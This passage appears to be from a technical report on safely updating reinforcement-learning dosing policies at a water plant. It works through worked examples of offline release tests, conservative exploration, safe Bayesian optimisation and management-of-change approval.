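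### Testing a candidate on the incumbent's records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a release test that uses existing records, so a candidate policy doesn't have to run the plant first. A program chooses one candidate using a fifth of the records and tests it on the rest. It uses separate records for the test because a search through thousands of policies will find some that perform well by luck on the records used to choose them. Testing even two candidates on the same data, each with a 5% error rate, could raise the chance of a wrong approval to 10%.

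The test multiplies the reward from each recorded run by a weight,

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

which measures how much likelier the candidate $\pi'$ was than the incumbent $\pi$ to make the same choices. If the incumbent sometimes takes every action the candidate might take, the weighted rewards average out to the candidate's true performance. The program then calculates a lower confidence limit on that average and releases the candidate only if the limit is at least as high as a chosen standard, such as the incumbent's performance. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

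Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the limit. A concentration inequality gives an exact guarantee for any bounded reward, provided the plant's behaviour doesn't change over time. A t-test assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, and a bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling the records 2,000 times. Both are approximate, so their true error rate can exceed the stated 5%.

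The exact method needs more data than the bootstrap. In 100,000 simulated trials at each sample size, with skewed data, it made no errors, although 5% were allowed, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%. Mountain Car is a standard test in which a weak engine must rock a car up a hill. With 50 runs of it, the exact method never changed the policy. It found improvements with 900 runs, or 400 with a refinement that reduces overfitting, while the bootstrap found them with as few as 50. The rate of wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% for every method, so the approximations caused no visible harm in this test.

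Later work sometimes describes approximate tests as guarantees. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the bootstrap limit to decide when a driving policy may replace its predecessor, and describes the improvement as guaranteed with high confidence. This release rule is reasonable, but its stated confidence is only approximate.

If the incumbent always doses 30 mg/L in some state and the candidate would dose 31, every recorded run that passes through that state gets a weight of zero. The weights also become extremely uneven over long runs. Suppose the incumbent is equally likely to choose 30 or 32 mg/L at each decision, and the candidate favours 32 by 60% to 40%. Over a day's 288 decisions, the average squared weight is $1.04^{288}$, or about 80,000. By the usual rule for weighted samples, engineers would need roughly 80,000 days of records to learn as much as they would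 from running the candidate for one day.

The risk also accumulates over repeated releases. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper on this point, stating that over $k$ rounds the chance of at least one bad release is at most $k$ times the error rate of each round. With a weekly test at 5%, that bound passes 100% within five months. To keep the risk over a year below 5%, engineers would have to run each weekly test at about 0.1%, which requires much more data.

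### Copying the incumbent where data are scarce

A new policy can avoid some of these risks by differing from the incumbent only where the records support the change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces a version of this idea called SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in each state in the records. Where the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy copies the incumbent's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions that meet the threshold.

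Suppose that in one state the incumbent chooses 30 mg/L 70% of the time, 32 mg/L 28% and 45 mg/L 2%, and the records contain too few examples of 45 mg/L. SPIBB keeps 45 mg/L at 2%, however high its estimated value, and gives the other 98% to either 30 or 32 mg/L. This prevents the error described earlier, in which training favors unfamiliar doses because their values are overestimated.

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the incumbent by no more than

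$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

minus the gain that the records predict. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee is exact, but the thresholds in the experiments were far too low for it to have any force. In a test maze with 25 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, a threshold of 20 makes the expression about 128 times the largest possible return when $\delta$ is 5%. No policy could lose that much.

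The experiments support SPIBB better than the theorem does. Laroche and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 random datasets and looked at the worst 1% of results. Ordinary offline learning beat the incumbent on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because the incumbent had tried some actions only once or twice. SPIBB's worst results stayed at or above the incumbent's performance, except with a low threshold and only ten recorded runs. A variant that can lower but not raise the probability of a rarely tried action usually did better still, although it has no guarantee.

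Counting visits to each state doesn't work with neural networks, because plant measurements almost never repeat exactly. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues counted similar states instead. Ordinary deep Q-learning from the records produced a policy that was worse than the incumbent on average, while SPIBB produced a better one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the fixed threshold with a limit on policy change that tightens as uncertainty grows, which let the method improve the policy more while keeping a guarantee. If the incumbent is an operator with no written rule, engineers must first estimate that person's policy from the records. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) addresses this problem.

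If the incumbent is deterministic, every alternative dose is too rare in the data for SPIBB to adopt, so the new policy reproduces the old one. The incumbent has to vary its doses first, perhaps with small random changes like those in Google's cooling trial.

### Saving up for a trial

By keeping a running total of reward, engineers can try an uncertain policy directly once the incumbent has accumulated enough reward to cover the possible loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, developed the method for bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and its choices don't affect later rewards.

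Let the incumbent's average reward be $\mu_0$ and the permitted loss be a fraction $\alpha$. After $t$ days, the budget is

$$Z_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_i-(1-\alpha)\mu_0t,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average reward of the option used on day $i$. The promise holds as long as the budget never becomes negative. With a 5% allowance, each incumbent day at the dosing plant adds $100-95=5$ points, so 20 days build up a budget of 100.

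Suppose a candidate might earn as little as 60 points a day. Each trial day could then use up $95-60=35$ points of the budget. The candidate can run for two days, which could reduce the budget to 30, but not for a third, which could take it to −5. After that, each further trial day requires running the incumbent for up to seven days first.

Good results allow more trial days. If the candidate averages 100 over its two days, Wu and colleagues' simplest confidence limits put its true average at at least about 77.5, assuming independent days, normally distributed rewards and a 5% error rate. The algorithm applies this lower limit to the past trial days as well, which raises the remaining budget from 30 to 65. Each new day now puts 17.5 points at risk, so the candidate can run for three more days.

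If the allowance is zero, running the incumbent never builds up a budget, so no uncertain option can run. Wu and colleagues also proved that part of the unavoidable loss from learning is inversely proportional to the allowance, so halving the allowance can double that part. Their guarantee covers average rewards, not the rewards the plant actually receives. Du, Wang and Huang (2020) applied the limit to actual rewards in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, but they assumed that the default option gives a known, constant reward. An incumbent whose daily reward varies by 10 points doesn't meet that assumption.

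### Bad trials can leave a bad state behind

In a bandit problem, switching back to the incumbent immediately restores its normal reward, but a plant may take much longer to recover. Suppose two trial days at 60 points foul the filter, and the incumbent then earns only 90 a day for ten days. Each of those ten days falls 5 points short of the required 95, so the 30 points left after the trial become a 20-point deficit, and the plant falls below its required total while the incumbent is running. Engineers should have allowed for 70 points of trial losses and 50 points of recovery losses. Building up those 120 points would have taken 24 days of running the incumbent instead of 20.

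Garcelon and colleagues built this kind of reserve into their algorithm. Before each trial, it estimates the candidate's long-run reward pessimistically and subtracts an allowance for how much the starting state could affect the total. They proved that the running total stays above the limit with high probability. However, the proof assumes that, under every policy, the system can eventually get from any state to any other. A trial that permanently damaged a filter membrane would violate that assumption.

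In the main experiment, the algorithm decides how much stock to order for a simulated shop with room for only six items. The best policy earns about 7% more than the incumbent. The algorithm met its performance guarantee throughout the first 15,000 decisions, while an unrestricted version often violated it. Learning was slow, though. Each run lasted 70,000 decisions, which would take eight months at one decision every 5 minutes, and a plant has far more possible states than the shop's seven.

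Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, extended the running total to continuous measurements and actions. Their exact confidence limits were too wide to be practical on Mountain Car, so they capped the margin of error at a value they chose. For neural networks, they estimated uncertainty from either a bootstrap, which is valid only with enough data, or the disagreement among several value networks, which has no proven error rate. On two simulated walking robots, they also had to tighten the allowance because the networks overestimated rewards. The policies then stayed within the limit most of the time. A running total is therefore a sensible way to ration trials on a large plant, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the value estimates.

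### A floor for every day

A constraint on the running total of reward would allow a very bad day after enough good ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the expected reward of every episode to stay above a floor. With high probability, its algorithm, StepMix, meets the floor in all episodes. Because surplus reward from one episode can't offset a shortfall in another, StepMix limits the risk within each episode.

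StepMix runs the incumbent for the first part of an episode and a new, more exploratory policy for the rest. It estimates the lowest plausible reward for each possible handover time and looks for the earliest time whose estimate meets the floor. Suppose the dosing policy made one decision an hour and the floor were 95. If a handover at 18:00 would yield at least 96 and one at 17:00 at least 94, StepMix would give the new policy a one-half chance of making the 17:00 decision. The expected reward would then be at least 95. As the estimates improve, the handover moves earlier until the new policy runs the whole day.

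The floor must be below the incumbent's average reward, or there is no room for trials. Part of the reward lost during learning grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two, so halving the gap by moving the floor from 95 to 97.5 could make that part four times as large. A floor on expected reward also doesn't prevent unlucky days. At the dosing plant, the incumbent's reward is below 95 on 31% of days.

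In simulations with five states, five actions and three decisions per episode, StepMix never fell below its performance floor and still found the best policy. The theory requires every episode to start from the same state. A simulation can be reset to meet this requirement, but a water plant starts each day with its filter and river in the condition they were in at the end of the previous day.

### How many days a direct test takes

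Because records alone will rarely be enough, engineers will usually have to run the candidate on the plant. Suppose the incumbent's average of 100 is known from long experience and the candidate truly averages 102. Engineers want at most a 5% chance of approving a candidate that is no better than the incumbent and an 80% chance of approving this one. If days are independent, they need

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times10}{2}\right)^2\approx155\ \text{days},$$

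where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for 5% error and 80% power.

Successive days are rarely independent, because a storm or a fouled filter affects several in a row. By the earlier formula for correlated readings, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the information from each day to a third, so the test takes about 464 days.

If the incumbent's average is also uncertain, engineers need about 310 independent days with each policy, or 620 in all. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) criticise the test by Thomas and colleagues for ignoring this uncertainty. If both averages are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, treating the incumbent's average as exact raises the chance of approving an equally good candidate from 5% to about 12%.

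Such long tests conflict with the main reason for learning in service. In the earlier model of a changing river, the best dose typically moves by about 6 mg/L over 155 days, so a candidate could be out of date by the time it passes. Engineers also cannot test nightly updates this way, because they could reliably detect only gains of about 25 points or more from one day's reward.

Engineers can shorten the test by requiring only that the candidate be no more than 5 points worse. A candidate as good as the incumbent would then need about 25 days to have an 80% chance of passing. But four releases in a row could each lose nearly 5 points, so engineers should compare each candidate with the original incumbent as well as the latest one.

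### Getting an answer sooner

| Test of a candidate against a known incumbent average, unless stated | Independent days needed |
|---|---|
| 2-point gain, one plant | 155 |
| 2-point gain, with river conditions explaining 75% of the variance | 39 |
| 2-point gain, on two matched treatment trains run side by side | 31 |
| 5-point gain, one plant | 25 |

Treatment trains are parallel lines of equipment that process the same river water, so they allow the same comparison as the two matching plants described earlier. The 31-day figure again assumes a correlation of 0.9 between daily rewards, and it doesn't require knowing the incumbent's average. Swapping the policies between trains partway through would help show whether better results came from the policy or the filter.

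A plant with one train can adjust for river conditions instead. Engineers use old records to predict the incumbent's reward from river turbidity, temperature and flow, then compare the candidate's reward with each day's prediction. They must use only measurements that the dose can't affect. Adjusting for the turbidity of the filtered water, for example, would remove part of the benefit they want to measure. The adjustment can also reduce the correlation between days, since much of that correlation comes from the weather.

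The number of days needed to detect a gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a test can be shorter if it counts only the days where the gain is concentrated. Suppose the candidate earns 10 points more than the incumbent on the 20% of days that follow rain and matches it on the rest. Its average gain is still 2 points, but seven days that follow rain would be enough to detect the difference, and collecting them would take about 35 calendar days. Cho and colleagues' method reduces the data needed in the same way, by counting only cases where the candidate and the incumbent would make different choices. It also uses a model of expected outcomes to remove some of the noise.

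### Testing several candidates, or only part of one

Many candidates fail a release test because one doubtful part of the policy keeps the test from detecting a real improvement elsewhere. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy abstain in doubtful cases, which the incumbent then handles. The algorithm finds a group of policies that perform almost equally well on the records and lets each abstain where it disagrees with the best one. It then uses fresh data to choose among the abstaining versions. This method follows the incumbent where good policies disagree, whereas SPIBB does so where an action has too few examples.

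A bonus for abstaining controls how often the policy abstains. Sawarni and colleagues tried five bonuses, from 0 to 0.20 on outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, and tested the resulting policies in turn on held-out data. Across more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method released a policy worse than the incumbent at most 5% of the time. With 500 or fewer records, testing the best-looking policy worked better. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements more often than the alternatives, including two versions of Thomas and colleagues' test, and gained more from them.

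The decisions in those simulations were independent, had only two options and had no later consequences. A similar daily decision at a dosing plant could be whether to raise the dose by 2 mg/L or hold it. Collecting a thousand daily records would take nearly three years, and the incumbent would need to have chosen each option with some minimum probability under all conditions.

Trying five policies on the same data requires a stricter test. The simplest correction, which Sawarni and colleagues use, divides the 5% error rate by five. At the dosing plant, that would raise the data needed for each comparison from 155 independent days to about 251. Cho and colleagues use a less strict correction for policies that act when a score passes a cutoff. Suppose the incumbent starts storm dosing when river turbidity reaches 20 NTU, and the candidates would start at 12, 15 or 18 NTU. Their results will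 be similar on most days, so the tests are correlated and don't need as strict a correction as unrelated ones. In tests on synthetic data and on records from a French job-counselling programme, the method detected improvements more often than existing approaches while keeping errors near the chosen rate. Its guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the number of records grows without limit.

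When candidates must run on the plant, engineers can save days by actively choosing which one to try next. They can start with estimates from the records, then repeatedly try the candidate with the highest plausible reward, provided the budget covers its lowest plausible reward. Wu and colleagues do this for separate options, while Daoudi and colleagues also use each run to update their estimates for similar policies. Active selection quickly discards bad candidates but does little to separate close ones. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, the upper limit on trials of an inferior option is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the best, so ruling out a candidate that is 2 points worse can take 100 times as many days as ruling out one that is 20 points worse.

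## Exploring with optimism about reward and pessimism about constraints

A candidate policy may select a dose that the plant has never used. Old records can't show how that dose would perform, so the plant has to test it. Some researchers argue that a controller must experiment to keep improving, but only where even the worst plausible outcome is acceptable. Reward budgets let a plant take more risk after past gains. This approach instead limits measured constraints such as turbidity, and past gains do not loosen those limits.

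### Two bounds for every dose

A confidence interval is a range, calculated from data, that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of independent measurements, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

The program treats reward optimistically. It scores each dose at the upper end of the reward interval, as if the dose were as good as the data allow. The amount it adds to the estimate is an exploration bonus, which is largest for doses the plant has rarely used. If such a dose turns out to be poor, the new data shrink the bonus and the program stops choosing it. The program treats constraints pessimistically, which also means using the upper end of the interval, because high turbidity is bad. It then chooses

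$$a_t=\arg\max_a\big[\hat r(a)+b_r(a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat c(a)+b_c(a)<c_{\max},$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ are the estimated reward and constraint measurement, $b_r$ and $b_c$ are the half-widths of their intervals, and $c_{\max}$ is the limit.

| Dose (mg/L) | Estimated daily reward | Optimistic reward | Estimated turbidity (NTU) | Pessimistic turbidity | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
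| 30 | 100 ± 1 | 101 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 26 | 102 ± 4 | 106 | 0.20 ± 0.06 | 0.26 | Yes |
| 22 | 103 ± 8 | 111 | 0.24 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | No |

With a turbidity limit of 0.30 NTU, the program tries 26 mg/L. Without the constraint, it would have tried 22 mg/L. If the turbidity estimate for 22 mg/L stays at 0.24 NTU, its interval must shrink from ±0.10 to less than ±0.06 before that dose is permitted. This takes about 2.8 times as much independent data. Until then, the plant has to collect data at nearby permitted doses and use a model of how turbidity changes with dose to estimate turbidity at 22 mg/L.

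The intervals in the table are for average turbidity, and individual readings can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. If the true average were 0.26 NTU and readings varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 9% would reach 0.30. Bloor and colleagues consider limits that hold at every step necessary for most plants, and meeting them requires engineers to allow for that variation too.

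### Starting from a policy known to be safe

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies the rule to whole policies and proves guarantees for it. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, works in episodes of $H$ decisions, with $S$ possible states and $A$ possible actions. The algorithm needs a policy that engineers already know to be strictly safe, meaning its expected cost per episode, $c^0$, is below the limit $\tau$.

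Before each episode, the program counts how many times, $N$, it has seen each action in each state at that point in an episode. It then calculates

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{\log(16S^2AHK/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $K$ is the planned number of episodes and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The program adds a multiple of $\beta$ to the estimated reward as a bonus, and $(1+HS)\beta$ to the estimated cost as a penalty. Among the policies whose penalised cost for the whole episode is at most $\tau$, it runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

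At the start there are no data, so every policy fails this test, including the safe one. Only a policy that engineers know to be safe from other evidence can run the plant and collect data without risk. OptPess-LP runs the safe policy until its penalised cost falls below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $\tau$. $c^0$ must be below $\tau$ because the penalty never shrinks to zero, so a policy with an expected cost exactly at the limit would never pass.

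Liu and colleagues measure learning by its regret, the total reward lost compared with running the best safe policy from the beginning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that OptPess-LP runs has an expected cost within the limit, and regret grows in proportion to

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c^0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

ignoring logarithms and terms that don't grow with $K$. Four times as many episodes double the total loss, so the average loss per episode halves.

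If engineers know that a strictly safe policy exists but not what it is, a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, can still learn. It penalizes constraint cost, raises the penalty when the estimated cost exceeds a deliberately tightened limit, and relaxes the tightening as data accumulate. It can break the constraint in early episodes, but the total excess stays below a constant however long it runs. That total is net, so a day one hour under the limit cancels a day one hour over.

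Zero violation means only that the expected cost stays within its limit, and a limit on an average still allows long periods of cloudy water.

### How long the safe policy stays in charge

The proofs also require far more data than a plant can supply. Suppose a simplified dosing plant has 10 states, 5 possible doses, 24 hourly decisions a day and a 5% permitted chance of failure. After a year, the program has tried any one dose in any one state at a given hour at most 365 times. The penalty still adds at least 58 to the estimated cost of each hour, although an hour's true cost can't exceed 1. OptPess-LP would therefore run the known safe policy all year without learning anything it could use. If the limit were one hour of cloudy water a day and the safe policy averaged half an hour, OptPess-LP wouldn't run its first experiment for tens of millions of years.

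Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) saw a milder version of this in *DOPE* when they implemented OptPess-LP, which kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the reward bonus and the cost penalty but adds more optimism by planning with the most favourable plant response that its intervals allow. They proved that the policies it runs are still safe with high probability, and that regret is lower by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

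The algorithms were tested on two simulated problems, with results averaged over 20 runs of each. One problem had three states, and the other was a media player that had to keep its buffer from emptying while using a fast connection for at most half of its ten decisions. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke the constraint. An algorithm without the cost penalty broke it repeatedly but learned fastest on the media problem. On that problem, DOPE's losses began to level off while OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a steady rate.

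These tests gave both algorithms a wide margin, because the safe policy used only a fifth of the constraint limit. The bound on how long DOPE must first run the safe policy grows with the inverse square of that margin, so halving the margin could make this period four times as long. For the simplified dosing plant, the bound is still millions of years, though that is about a tenth of OptPess-LP's. Actual progress could be much faster than these worst-case bounds, but engineers who use narrower intervals to speed it up lose the proof.

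### Expanding a safe set outward

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, needs much less data because it assumes that similar settings have similar effects. It normally tunes a few numbers, such as a dose or a controller's gains, instead of a neural network. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of every setting and gives a standard deviation for each prediction.

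The original version also uses the steepest slope the true relationship could have. Suppose average turbidity can rise by at most 0.02 NTU for each mg/L removed from the dose. The upper bound at 26 mg/L is 0.26, which is 0.04 below the limit, so doses down to about 24 are also safe. If readings at 24 then give an estimate of 0.22 ± 0.04, the upper bound there is also 0.26, and the safe set extends to about 22. The safe set now includes the dose forbidden in the table, and the plant has not tried anything that could plausibly break the limit.

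At each step SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best and those whose results might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the widest interval. Many trials can therefore serve only to find the boundary of the safe set. In *GoSafe*, a related method for robots, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) suggest stopping the expansion once the safe set is large enough.

The method's safety depends on its intervals being valid, and the usual intervals have not been proven valid. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 studies of automatic tuning on hardware and found that most practical uses of safe methods set the half-width to a constant, such as two or three standard deviations. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested a half-width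 of two standard deviations. They gave SafeOpt a Gaussian process that matched the simulated function and a valid bound on the function's slope. SafeOpt still broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

Wider intervals backed by a valid proof kept the algorithm safe in experiments. But calculating those intervals requires an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a measure of the function's complexity. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that a bound that is too high makes exploration overcautious, while one that is too low can make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the bound from data and proves a safety guarantee for the result.

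Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that ordinary engineering knowledge can't supply the complexity bound. Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on the maximum slope and the largest possible measurement error. Engineers can often estimate these from physics or a detailed simulator, and can check whether the numbers are sensible. That makes LoSBO the better choice for a plant, although the slope may be much steeper in a storm. Engineers also can't safely measure the slope by experiment, because they would need to know it already to choose safe experiments.

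SafeOpt's settings also involve a trade-off between speed and safety. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) compared methods for tuning a linear drive before trying one on the real machine. SafeOpt caused five violations when it adjusted the Gaussian process's settings during the run. Fixing those settings eliminated the violations but slowed learning. Because SafeOpt deliberately samples near the boundary, the researchers chose a different method, with extra safety measures, for the real machine. The method in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, 2024) did better on a real electric motor, tuning several linked controllers in fewer trials than other safe methods without ever breaking the hard safety limit.

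Most of the other safe applications that Stenger and colleagues list involve drones, rotating drives, pendulums and legged robots. There is less evidence from process industries. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a project that tuned an isotope-separation process with about 80% fewer constraint violations. A drinking-water plant would need to eliminate the remaining 20% too.

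### An offline-trained policy as the fallback

A policy trained offline can supply the known safe behaviour that these methods need. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that can fall back on such a policy while a new one explores. Before each action, SOOPER adds the constraint cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it took the new policy's proposed action and then followed the offline policy. It takes the proposed action if the total is within the budget, and otherwise uses the offline policy's action.

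Suppose the dosing plant's budget is two cloudy readings a day and it has already had one. The new policy proposes 22 mg/L. The program estimates that this dose, followed by the offline policy, could cause up to 1.4 more cloudy readings. The total of 2.4 would exceed the budget, so the offline policy sets the dose instead. If a dose of 26 mg/L could cause at most 0.3 more, the program would allow it.

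Between episodes, SOOPER trains the new policy in a model learned from all the data so far. Each simulated run ends when the offline policy would take over, and the new policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the offline policy would go on to earn. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely do better. Bonuses for visiting uncertain states encourage it to explore and enlarge the range of behaviour the test allows.

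Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres to reach a goal. The initial policy came from a physics-based simulator, and the car made 60 decisions a second. Over five repetitions, fine-tuning on the real car roughly doubled the reward while average costs stayed within the limit. In five simulated tasks where the plant differed from the training simulator, SOOPER was the only method to satisfy the constraints in every task. The other methods included two standard algorithms that engineers might use instead.

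The car is real hardware with delays in its actuators and position measurements, so this is good evidence that the fallback works outside simulation. But the car produces data far faster than a plant, with as many decisions in one minute of driving as in 12.5 days of dosing. In a separate simulated test, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policy on two million recorded steps, which would take 19 years to collect at the dosing plant.

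SOOPER's guarantee also depends on the fallback being safe under every plausible model of the plant, and on episodes restarting from a suitable state. Wendl and colleagues leave open the problems of learning without restarts and of meeting constraints that must hold in particular states, both of which arise at a water plant. An offline policy trained on data with few storms is also a poor fallback during a storm, even if it is safe in clear water.

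*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single pessimistic estimate with a set of sampled, plausible models of the system. A policy must satisfy the constraints in all of them. The algorithm encourages exploration through a constraint on the model's uncertainty, so it needs no separate bonus. The researchers report safe learning on a real robot. At the dosing plant, this would mean testing each policy against models with weak coagulant, cold water and a fouled filter. The method would miss any danger that none of the sampled models contained.

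### When a plant makes the intervals wrong

The proofs by Liu and colleagues and by Wendl and colleagues assume that measurement errors are independent, but the errors in successive turbidity readings are correlated. At the correlation of 0.95 given earlier, a day's 288 readings carry only about as much information as seven independent ones, so a program that ignores the correlation will make its intervals about six times too narrow. The interval at 26 mg/L should then be about ±0.37 instead of ±0.06, and the dose should not be allowed.

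A poor choice of model can do similar damage even when predictions look accurate. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) tested different assumptions about smoothness on a small simulated system. Under one widely used assumption, the model explained about 91% of the variation in the results, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 34% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have to be about 4.5 times wider to contain 95% of true values. The researchers recommend checking intervals on data held back from training and widening them until they contain the stated share. This works for doses the plant has already used, but it can't confirm that the intervals are right for untried doses.

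During the dead time, a program can try six doses before any evidence arrives, and if the model is wrong, all six could be harmful. It is safer to hold one trial dose until its effect is clear. Even then, software that returns to 30 mg/L at the first cloudy reading can't undo the doses already added, so a failed trial causes at least half an hour of cloudy water. A pessimistic forecast has to include that half hour, and the state has to include the recent doses that cause it.

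Operators can measure some constrained quantities, such as the aluminium that certain coagulants leave in treated water, only in a laboratory. If a result takes a day to arrive, the program makes 288 decisions in the meantime. With one sample a week, halving the width of an interval based on 12 samples takes another 36 weeks. For constraints like these, engineers would do better to let the program explore only doses within a range that past samples already support.

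The limit itself may be uncertain, as with the pressure at which a filter membrane starts to get damaged. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) presents an algorithm that estimates unknown limits as it learns. It can use a pessimistic estimate of each limit, but the bound on total violation still grows with the square root of the number of episodes. That may be tolerable for a limit on energy use, but not for a pressure limit where the first serious violation could ruin the membrane.

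Old data also lose value as the river changes. Suppose the half-width of ±0.06 is two standard deviations, and the average turbidity at 26 mg/L drifts randomly with a standard deviation of 0.005 NTU a day. Without new trials, the half-width reaches ±0.10 after 64 days, and the dose is no longer allowed. To handle drift, Stenger and colleagues describe building it into the model or discarding old data. Either way, the plant has to keep repeating experiments so that doses it has already found safe remain allowed.

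When no action passes the test, OptPess-LP and SOOPER use their known policy. Tonini and colleagues' controller can instead relax its safety condition, at a high penalty, so that it always has an action to take. A plant needs some fallback of this kind, but engineers should log every relaxation as a failure of the guarantee.

Pessimism can also stop learning during normal operation. Suppose cloudier river water raises average turbidity at a dose of 30 mg/L to 0.27 ± 0.02 NTU. The upper bound is then 0.29 NTU, only 0.01 below the limit. With a maximum slope of 0.02 NTU per mg/L, the dose can fall by only 0.5 mg/L, which would change turbidity by at most 0.01 NTU. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 0.03 NTU, estimating the new average to within ±0.005 takes 144 independent readings, or about 20 days of normal data. The river may well have changed by then. Engineers can save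 experiments for clear water, when there is more room below the limit, but they will learn little about the dose to use in a storm.

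## Requiring a person to approve each update

Statistical tests and pessimistic forecasts can block a bad update automatically, but they rest on assumptions that may fail undetected when the river changes. Many plant engineers would rather have a named person decide, as they already do when someone wants to replace a pump or rewrite an operating procedure. That person can approve individual actions, with the policy recommending each dose and an operator entering it, or approve only updates, after which the updated policy sets doses on its own.

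### Approving doses and approving policies

Engineers often call approving individual actions "advisory mode". Its main advantage is that operators judge each request in familiar terms, such as 34 mg/L for this morning's water. They can look at the river, phone the laboratory and refuse. Even if the policy's parameters changed every 5 minutes, no version would control the pump. ENEOS Materials ran its column this way for six months, and Control Global quotes the company's manager as saying that the long review helped operators understand and trust the model.

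The drawback of approving each update is the labour it requires. The dosing policy makes 288 recommendations a day, and if operators can review only two or three per shift, the plant loses most of the benefit of frequent adjustment. Approving each dose also doesn't make the sequence safe, because an operator can accept several modest increases during the dead time, before seeing the effect of the first. The screen should therefore show the total change over the past 30 minutes beside each new request.

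Approving an update takes one signature, which covers 288 doses a day. This keeps the benefit of automation and fits the way plants already manage modifications. But approving an update is harder than approving a single dose, because an operator can judge a dose against current readings, while the person who releases a policy has to anticipate what it will do in a storm that may be months away.

### When an update counts as a change

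Chemical plants have a formal process for approving changes, called management of change. To show why it is needed, engineers usually cite the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people after a temporary bypass pipe that nobody had properly designed gave way.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires management of change under 29 CFR 1910.119(l), which the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, prints in full. The rule covers processes that hold listed chemicals above a threshold, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. Coagulants aren't on the list, so the dosing line would normally fall outside it. Where the rule does apply, the employer needs written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. The exception is a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the same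 design specification. Before any change, the procedures must address:

- its technical basis;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any modifications to operating procedures;
- the time period it needs;
- who must authorise it.

The employer chooses the approver. It must also inform and train the affected operators and maintenance staff before the changed process starts up.

Paragraph (l) mentions neither software nor learning. The rule's non-mandatory guidelines list computer program revisions among the changes to manage, but they also let operators adjust the process within its established limits. A nightly parameter update resembles a program revision because it changes how the plant will respond to the same readings. It also resembles an operator's adjustment, because every resulting dose may still lie within the approved range. Neither paragraph (l) nor the guidelines address a program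 that changes its own parameters.

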